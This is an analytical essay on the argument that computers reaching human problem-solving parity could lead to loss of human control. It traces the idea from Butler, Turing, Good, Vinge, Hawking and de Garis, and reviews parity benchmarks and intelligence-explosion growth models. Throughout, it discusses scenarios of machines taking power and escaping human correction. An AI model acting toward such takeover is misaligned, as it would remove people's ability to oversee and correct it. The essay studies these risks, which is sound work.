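# If Computers Match Humans at Problem-Solving: Loss of Control and the Case for Restricting Advanced AI

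## The argument and where it comes from

One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the assumption that computers will one day solve problems as well as people do. If that happens, the argument goes, computers will soon solve problems better than people, and power will pass to them. Humanity then has three options: let the machines take control, restrict their development, or alter human beings so that they can compete. Versions of the argument date back to the 1860s, and novelists, mathematicians and physicists have all contributed to it.

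People who discuss the argument today use some terms that most of those authors did not have. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive work, including fields as different as mathematics and negotiation. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. A system can be very capable without being aligned, and the reverse is also possible.

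### Hawking's answer to *Focus*

In early September 2001 the German news magazine *Focus* published an interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking about the danger of computers taking over and two ways of improving humans. Angelica (2001) published his original English text later that month in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. In it, Hawking compared how quickly humans and computers could improve. He said genetic engineering would let people make human DNA more complex and so "improve the human race", but anyone who changed the genetic code would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect. Computers, he said, doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. (At that rate they would double twelve times, a gain of about 4,000-fold, before the first modified children grew up.) Hawking saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He wanted direct connections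 between brains and computers to be developed urgently, so that computers would add to human intelligence.

The newspapers led with genetic modification. In *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, Paton Walsh (2001) reported in the *Observer* that Hawking recommended it as a way to keep ahead of computers. Carrell (2001) gave much the same account in the *Independent*, in *Hawking*, and Rees presented it to New Zealanders as a choice between changing our DNA and falling behind.

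Angelica, writing for KurzweilAI.net, complained that this was wrong. *Focus* had asked Hawking to forecast which successor to mankind was more probable, robots with superior intelligence or a genetically engineered super race. He replied that genetic engineering was possible but slow, and he urged only the brain connection. Angelica blamed the translation from English into German and back.

The complaint is about half right. The most damaging line in the press reports quoted Hawking as saying that "we should follow this road" if biological systems are to remain superior to electronic ones. It appears in the Associated Press's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.* (2001) and in both British papers, but not in the English text that Hawking supplied. Still, it doesn't look like a translator invented it. Three years earlier, in his White House lecture *Science in the Next Millennium*, Hawking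 had said that the human race needs to become more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones". IT World Canada reported that *Focus* ran the interview beside an introduction to his forthcoming book, so the editors had other words of his available, and the line may have come from that material.

The wording of the *Focus* question is weaker evidence than Angelica supposed. In October 2001, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, Highfield (2001) put it to Hawking that he disapproved of genetically modified humans and thought them inevitable, yet argued that they were necessary because of AI. Although this was a quite different question, Hawking replied with the same paragraph he gave *Focus*, word for word, evidently a stock answer, and did not dispute the word "necessary". His call for brain connections was a recommendation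 however it is translated, and the newspapers did report it, lower down the page.

Hawking's 1998 lecture is probably the best guide to what he meant. He said in it that he was not advocating human genetic engineering as a good thing, but that he expected it to happen within the next thousand years whether people wanted it or not, because someone somewhere would try it. So in 2001 he was forecasting genetic improvement, warning that it would be slow, and recommending brain-computer links. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had only the press version to go on, dismissed the genetic route as "absurdly slow" and welcomed the links in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). His view was closer to Hawking's than either man could have known from the headlines. Hawking repeated the comparison of 18 years with 18 months in 2014, in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, but concluded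 more bleakly that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

The stock answer has a gap, because the 18-month figure concerns speed and memory, and a fast computer with a large memory need not be intelligent. Hawking had tried to close this gap in the White House lecture. He reasoned that complicated chemical molecules make humans intelligent, so equally complicated circuits could make computers act intelligently. The computers of 1998 were less complex than an earthworm's brain, but he thought their complexity would probably keep growing until they rivalled the human brain, and that intelligent computers could then presumably design better ones. He did not suggest in 1998 or 2001 that anyone should restrict their development.

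### From Butler to Vinge

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that people were making their own successors. He was living in New Zealand and had recently read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants ever had. People were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans. He concluded that people would end up standing to machines as horses and dogs stand to people.

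Butler thought that life under the machines might be rather comfortable for humans. Machines would need humans to feed, repair and breed them, and so would look after them as farmers look after cattle. He then called for the destruction of every machine, without exception. He added that if anyone said this was impossible, it would prove that human servitude had already begun.

The letter is partly a joke (it includes a passage on the courtship of steam engines), and Butler later moved away from its conclusion. In "Lucubratio Ebria", an 1865 essay now in his *Canterbury Pieces*, he treated machines as extra limbs. He called a human being with tools a "vertebrate machinate mammal", whose mind has grown along with the body's reach. Within two years, he had sketched machines domesticating humans, humans abolishing machines, and the two merging.

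*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of the literature from Samuel Butler to the 1950s, found that takeover by intelligent machines was the most prominent theme and that most writers thought the rise of such machines inevitable. Only Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English, dwelt on whether humans could control the robots' reproduction. Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal thought such control would probably require giving up technological development altogether. The early literature contains little about partial measures, such as limiting some machines but not others.

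The mathematician Alan Turing applied Butler's idea to computers in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

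In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that it could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

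The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had no faith in that proviso. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought laws against it would merely ensure that someone else got it first, and that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces would probably be an easier way to achieve it.

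### De Garis's three camps

Vinge treats all three responses as engineering prospects, while the computer scientist Hugo de Garis presented them as political parties. In 2008, in *The Artilect War*, he predicted that the dominant political question of the century would be whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines with mental capacities far above the human level.

De Garis estimated the gap between brains and future machines by counting operations. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, each signalling at up to 10 bits per second, which gives 10¹⁶ bits per second. A hand-held device that stored one bit per atom and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second would reach about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, and a machine the size of an asteroid would reach about 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. These figures count only raw switching. De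 Garis granted that fast hardware is not intelligent by itself, and relied on neuroscience to supply the principles that would make it intelligent.

Over this prospect he expected humanity to split.

The *Cosmists* want to build artilects. Some of their reasons are close to religious. They see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being, and building such beings as building gods. They also argue that once artificial brains are the world's largest industry, its growth will be hard to stop, and that neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry can risk letting the other get ahead. These last two arguments are reasons to expect artilects, but not reasons to want them.

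The *Terrans* want to forbid artilects. They fear that machines so superior to humans might see people as pests and wipe them out. They expect engineers to build artilects by evolutionary methods, making them too complex to predict, and they accuse the Cosmists of risking other people's lives. A ban would be useless once artilects exist, so De Garis inferred that the Terrans would strike first, and that the war would kill billions. He based that number on very little evidence, extending a curve of deaths in major wars from Napoleon's time through the two world wars.

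The *Cyborgs* want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope this would end the dispute, since there would be no humans left behind for the machines to threaten. The Terrans count the Cyborgs as Cosmists, because they see hardly any difference between an artilect and a brain with that much machinery attached. De Garis seems to have partly agreed, since he began in 1989 with only the Cosmists and the Terrans, and even in 2008 he wrote of two camps, "arguably three".

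He used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. The vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a lecture on artilects are an unusual sample, but the result suggests that the choice did not look obvious to those who had just heard the case.

The camps match the three responses closely enough to be useful. Cosmists would cede control, Terrans would restrict AI, and Cyborgs would enhance humans. The match is weakest for the Cosmists, who would give up control deliberately, because a society with no Cosmists might also bargain control away or give it up gradually. The Terrans want a complete ban, which is the most extreme form of restriction.

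### The five premises

None of these authors set the argument out step by step. Assembled from their work, it has five premises:

1. Computers will reach problem-solving parity.
2. Parity will give way to superiority.
3. Superior problem-solving brings power.
4. Power held by machines means loss of human control.
5. The only responses are ceding control, restriction and human enhancement.

*Problem-solving parity* is the point at which computers solve problems as well as humans across a stated range of tasks. The range matters because computers passed parity in arithmetic long ago without any loss of human control. Here it is roughly all the cognitive work that people do, so premise 1 amounts to a forecast of AGI. Among the responses, *ceding control* means letting AI systems hold decisive power, whether people choose this, bargain for it or let it happen gradually. *Restriction* means any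 binding limit on developing advanced AI, from licensing to a complete ban. *Human enhancement* means raising human cognitive ability by genetic, surgical or computational means.

The premises are different kinds of claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on them. Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about a technology. Premise 2 presupposes premise 1, but computers might reach the human level and stay near it. Superiority could range from a modest lead over humans, which would satisfy premise 2, to superintelligence.

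Premise 3 is a causal claim about the effects of problem-solving ability. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can still accept it because of what human ability did to other animals, a comparison like the one Vinge drew. The premise fails if power depends mainly on things a computer could lack however well it solved problems, such as property, legal authority, or the loyalty of people with guns.

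Premise 4 makes a causal claim, but it also depends on what it means for machines to "hold" power in a sense that shuts humans out. Whether they do depends on whose aims the machines pursue and whether people can still correct them. A general, for example, can control an army that is stronger than the general. Alignment therefore bears more directly on this premise than on any other. Good's proviso about docility is also relevant, because he expected machines far beyond any human but left open the possibility that people would control them.

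Premise 5, "the three-way choice", is that the three responses are the only workable ones. A single workable fourth response would refute it, even if premises 1 to 4 are all true. The premise allows the responses to be combined. For example, a government could restrict AI for thirty years and spend the time on human enhancement.

Because premises 1 to 4 form a chain, doubts about them compound. If someone gives premise 1 a probability of 80 per cent, and gives each of the next three 80 per cent assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The probability of losing control is a different figure, since there are other ways to lose it. Butler described one that involved dependence. He thought people were already growing subservient to machines because more and more of them spent their lives tending them, even though no machine of 1863 was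 anywhere near parity across human cognitive work. Refuting premise 1, 2 or 3 would therefore rule out the route to losing control that the chain describes, but not Butler's.

A Cosmist, a Terran and a Cyborg could also accept all five premises and still disagree about what to do. To argue from these premises for restriction, a Terran has to add that ceding control would be bad, that enhancement would fail or come too late, and that a restriction would hold and its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

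## What parity in problem-solving means and how close it is

Premise 1 is that computers will match people across roughly all cognitive work. No test covers that whole range, so researchers have defined human-level performance in several narrower ways. By December 2026, AI systems had passed some of these thresholds but remained well short of others.

### Four definitions

The simplest way to measure parity is to give a machine and a person the same problem and compare their answers. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for this. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scale grades narrow tasks separately from general ability, since a chess engine can be superhuman at chess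 and unable to do anything else.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) required an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across the full range of human abilities. They split cognition into ten broad abilities, following a standard theory from the psychology of intelligence, and gave each a tenth of the marks. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60. Neither scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Equal weights overstate how capable such an uneven system is, because a total inability to form memories lowers the score by only ten points out of a hundred, though it would make a person nearly unemployable.

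Paid work is a more practical measure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent passes a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the paid professional's.

The most demanding definition concerns whole occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) counts an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that did a lawyer's job perfectly at ten times the price wouldn't meet this definition. The definition also covers physical work, which premise 1 leaves out.

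### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is where AI systems have most clearly overtaken people on set problems. In mid-2025, models were reported to have matched the best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that agents running an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing research problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, the average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by a public model. The blogger thezvi reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the solved problems included 90 of the 500 top-ranked open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal versions of its model Claude.

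OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and its agents failed on roughly nine in ten. Their record should be compared with that of human mathematicians, who had solved none of these problems, in many cases after decades of trying.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The common objection that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which brute search can sometimes do, looks wrong. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

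A better objection is that mathematicians do more than solve stated problems. In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, a mathematician with 45 years in the field argued that the job also includes understanding why a proof works and asking good questions. The mathematician's example was compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors had to suspect that this was possible before there was any theorem to prove, and the mathematician doubted that current AI would have asked the question by itself. Understanding is also difficult when a proof is as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 250,000 pages. These points don't count against parity in *solving* open problems, but they do make "parity in mathematics" a larger claim than the results support.

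### How long a task can agents complete?

The research organisation METR measures parity by the length of task that an AI agent can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. In simplified form the curve is

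p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces the growth in horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the agents were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, above which METR considers its older task set unreliable. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later estimated 30 or 40 hours for the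 strongest available models by extrapolating from another index.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar and wanted figures for 95 or 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish these because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but the curve can be used to estimate them roughly. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 per cent success was about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, which makes β about 1. The same curve gives about 50 minutes at 95 per cent and 10 minutes at 99 per cent. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that Marcus has a point where work must be reliable.

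The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

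How much these tasks resemble ordinary work matters more. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin pointed to differences from ordinary work that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. Data from inside the AI companies suggest that these differences are large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A rough interpolation puts the 50 per cent horizon for this work between two and three hours, even though the agents were newer than Mythos Preview.

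In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy writer and technologist Ramez Naam estimates that the real-work horizon at 80 per cent success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to the task, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark would overstate the length of real tasks that agents can handle by a factor of three or four.

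### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is based on work that people were paid to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The projects average at least 25 hours each. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications among the fields.

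In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Parity with professionals on this index would mean a score somewhere below 100 per cent. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did the same projects, some of the results would be worse than the originals and would fail. A score of 41.3 is therefore closer to parity than its distance from 100 suggests.

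The jump from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent may also reflect a smaller change in the underlying ability. Suppose that a project has 20 independent steps and that one bad step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 83 per cent of the time will finish about 2.5 per cent of projects. If its reliability at each step rises to 96 per cent, it will finish over 40 per cent of projects. To finish 90 per cent, it would need 99.5 per cent reliability at each step. Real projects are less simple, and people can often repair a bad step, but the calculation shows how a system with impressive skills can still fail at most complete jobs.

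### A system that proves theorems and fails at freelance work

GPT-6 Astra is close to being such a system. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record on the mathematical part of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Yet it failed almost four in five of the freelance projects. Would premise 1 be true if a slightly stronger version also proved famous theorems?

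Solving famous open problems in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine can do work that only a person can judge, such as drawing a floor plan. Those problems are among the hardest for humans, but that does not necessarily make them the hardest for a machine. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, found a recent speed-up in AI progress mainly in mathematics and programming, where checking is easy.

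Direct evidence about such work shows weaker performance by AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, which included some tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

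Premise 1 covers roughly all cognitive work, so it is not yet true of this system. But the freelance failures are not all equally relevant. A machine that couldn't animate a cartoon might still be able to do everything that matters for the later premises, which are about power and control. Those premises depend on professional-standard performance at the work by which people run things and keep them on course, such as research, engineering, planning, management and negotiation. Set problems are too narrow a test of that, and the full range of human abilities is broader than necessary. Requiring that machines actually replace people in every occupation would also be the wrong test, because a society that had gone that far would already have handed over much of the control that the argument is supposed to show it losing.

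The definition based on paid work fits best, provided it covers these kinds of work as well as self-contained projects. By that standard, AI systems are below parity in December 2026, and their weak results on judgement matter more than their strong results on theorems.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of parity depend heavily on the definition, sometimes more than they should. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first. The 69-year gap is a reason not to rely on any single date.

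In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", by which he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. In November 2026, he provisionally put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at 65 per cent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg and the panel could both be right, because a typical person performs far below the 90th percentile of every profession. The argument requires a level of ability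 between these two thresholds.

The record of past forecasts is a reason to bring the later dates forward. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts also underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also underestimated the length of tasks AI could complete. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest METR horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March this already felt much too conservative.

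However, these misses mostly concern benchmarks and revenue, and some forecasters have overestimated progress on messier work. Naam found that the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast from 2025, overstated the length of real research tasks that agents could complete by more than a hundredfold. The 2047 and 2050 dates should therefore move forward by less than the mathematics results alone might suggest. The kind of parity the argument requires could plausibly arrive within a few years, but it also wouldn't be surprising if it took two decades or more.

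## Why parity might not last

A computer program that matched people at problem-solving could surpass them by running as many fast copies, or by having those copies help design a better program. Either would be enough to support Premise 2, that parity will give way to superiority.

### Copies and speed

Training a good engineer takes more than twenty years, and nobody can duplicate the result, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out that even if the first AGI were expensive to develop, copies would be cheap, so it could spread quickly.

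The chips that train a model can also run it, so the speed of training gives a rough idea of how many copies could run at once. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 100 days, the chips process about 1.74 million tokens a second. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Running the finished model takes only about two, because nothing has to be adjusted. The same chips could therefore produce three times as many tokens, about 5.2 million a second, whatever the model's size. If a digital worker needs 10 tokens a second to keep up with a person, the chips could run about 520,000 workers.

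Digital workers wouldn't need rest, so 520,000 of them would work all 168 hours of the week. That would match the total hours of about 2.2 million full-time employees working about 40 hours each.

The calculation assumes that chips are as busy running the model as training it, but chips that generate text often sit idle waiting for data from memory. It also ignores the computation needed to read long documents. Nobody knows how many tokens of machine reasoning are worth a second of human thought. If a model reached parity only by reasoning at enormous length, there might be thousands of workers rather than hundreds of thousands.

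A large developer has more chips than it uses for one training run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's current chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The paper's 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

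Developers can also run fewer AIs at higher speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes a scenario that goes from 30,000 AI researchers thinking 30 times as fast as people to 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. This is equivalent to going from 900,000 researchers working at human speed to 3.6 billion. Davidson and Houlden called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. A reader of the paper objected that half the inputs to one of its central estimates came from asking five employees of AI labs to guess.

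Speed is more useful than numbers when work has to be done in sequence. A worker 30 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in 12 days, but 30 ordinary workers can't always divide a year's thinking between them. Numbers don't replace talent either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, noted that the standard growth models have the odd implication that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

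So half a million copies of a competent professional would amount to a very large, fast organisation of competent professionals, not a genius. Such an organisation is enough to support the modest version of premise 2. If AI systems reached parity in research, planning and management at anything like present running costs, their owners could soon outstaff any human institution. Parity could last as a rough balance only if these systems were very expensive to run or chips were scarce.

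### Are human minds already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be superior to human minds in a deeper sense. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers". Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks that people can similarly understand anything that can be understood. In his view, an AGI would be a universal explainer too. It might be faster or have a better memory, but people can make up for that by using computers, and it would have no ideas that people couldn't understand.

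Deutsch's claim has no proof comparable to the one for computers. Even if it is right, universality concerns what is possible with unlimited time. A laptop from 1990 and a modern data centre are equally universal, but only the data centre is fast enough to be useful for forecasting tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a mathematician could presumably follow any given page of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but reading all 250,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

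Deutsch's view would rule out machines with ideas that people could never understand, but machines could still surpass people by being faster and more numerous. That may be enough to support the later premises. His remedy is for people to use the same hardware, which works only as long as the human member doesn't slow the team down.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on the observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore also be better at designing its successor.

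The argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, the sequence could continue indefinitely but become very slow. The pace depends on whether the designers improve faster than the problem gets harder.

A simple model makes this exact. Hold the number of chips fixed. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S doubles the research that the chips can do. Let E be all the research effort spent so far, and let r be the number of times S doubles when E doubles, so that

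S ∝ Eʳ

Suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S. For S to double again, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but a workforce twice as productive supplies it. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the last, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 years, which is impossible, so r would eventually have to fall as software approached its limits. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so if the first took a year, the first four would take 15 years.

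### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli collected other published estimates and added a new one. The last two columns of the table below show the results of applying the formula above to the central estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast |
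| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 | never |
| Efficiency of recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 | 51 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 | 20 |
| Computer vision (separate estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 | 16 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 | 7 |

The last column suggests that the debate focuses too much on whether r exceeds 1. At r = 1.07, software would have to improve more than two-quadrillionfold before progress was ten times as fast, and it is hard to believe that fixed chips would allow that much improvement. At r = 1.89, a 128-fold improvement would be enough. Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. By the formula, reaching that speed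 at r = 1.2 would take a millionfold improvement in software.

The estimates are also fragile. Tadepalli calculated r by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency, which rose about 2.5-fold a year, by that of research staff at leading companies, which grew about 2.4-fold. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and r depends directly on that rate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the chess estimate has the best data, but chess programs are a small and old branch of AI. The paper calls the evidence inconclusive but advises preparing for accelerating growth.

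In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion, because it requires sustained growth of a kind that should be assumed only on strong evidence. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and physics limits how far hardware can improve. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess.

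The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in that ratio. Diminishing returns are a better objection, but r already accounts for them, and its central estimates are mostly above 1. Thorstad is right that these estimates are too uncertain to establish an explosion.

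But slowing growth can still be very fast. Suppose r is only 0.83, and replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of digital ones cuts the time for the first doubling to a month. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take less than two years. So even if Thorstad is right that there will be no sustained explosion, AI could end up far ahead of people.

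### Work that stays at human speed

The model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do a share h of it at human speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people still do a share h of the work, research can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/h, however fast AI becomes. With a tenth of the work left to people, AI that was 100 times as fast would speed up research by a factor of 9.2, and infinitely fast AI by a factor of 10. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its own researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

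The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, though, and researchers can change the mix. If trials become almost effortless to run, a team can try a hundred variants instead of carefully choosing one. In Tadepalli's model, σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and the ceiling on the speed-up becomes (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)). When σ is 0, this is just 1/h. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, leaving a tenth of the work to people would allow a speed-up of about 370 times, given unlimited AI labour for everything else. Since plausible values of σ run from 0 to 0.83, the work left to people could limit the speed-up severely or hardly at all.

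The share h also shrinks as AI improves. Tadepalli estimated the rate from the growth of METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of its tasks. On this estimate, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do each time the horizon doubles. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Automation spread fast enough for an explosion in 85 per cent of them, efficiency improved fast enough in 56 per cent, and both conditions held in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warned against reading that last figure as the probability of an explosion.

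The 85 per cent figure is probably too high. It rests on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard to automate, and METR's tasks underrepresent the messy work and judgement that AI agents are worst at. If choosing what to investigate remained hard for AI regardless of the task's length, h would stop falling.

### Chips and experiments

AI researchers have to train a model to test a new training method, which uses chips, but the growth model above assumes that only thinking matters. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledged that such a growth model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a great deal and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need.

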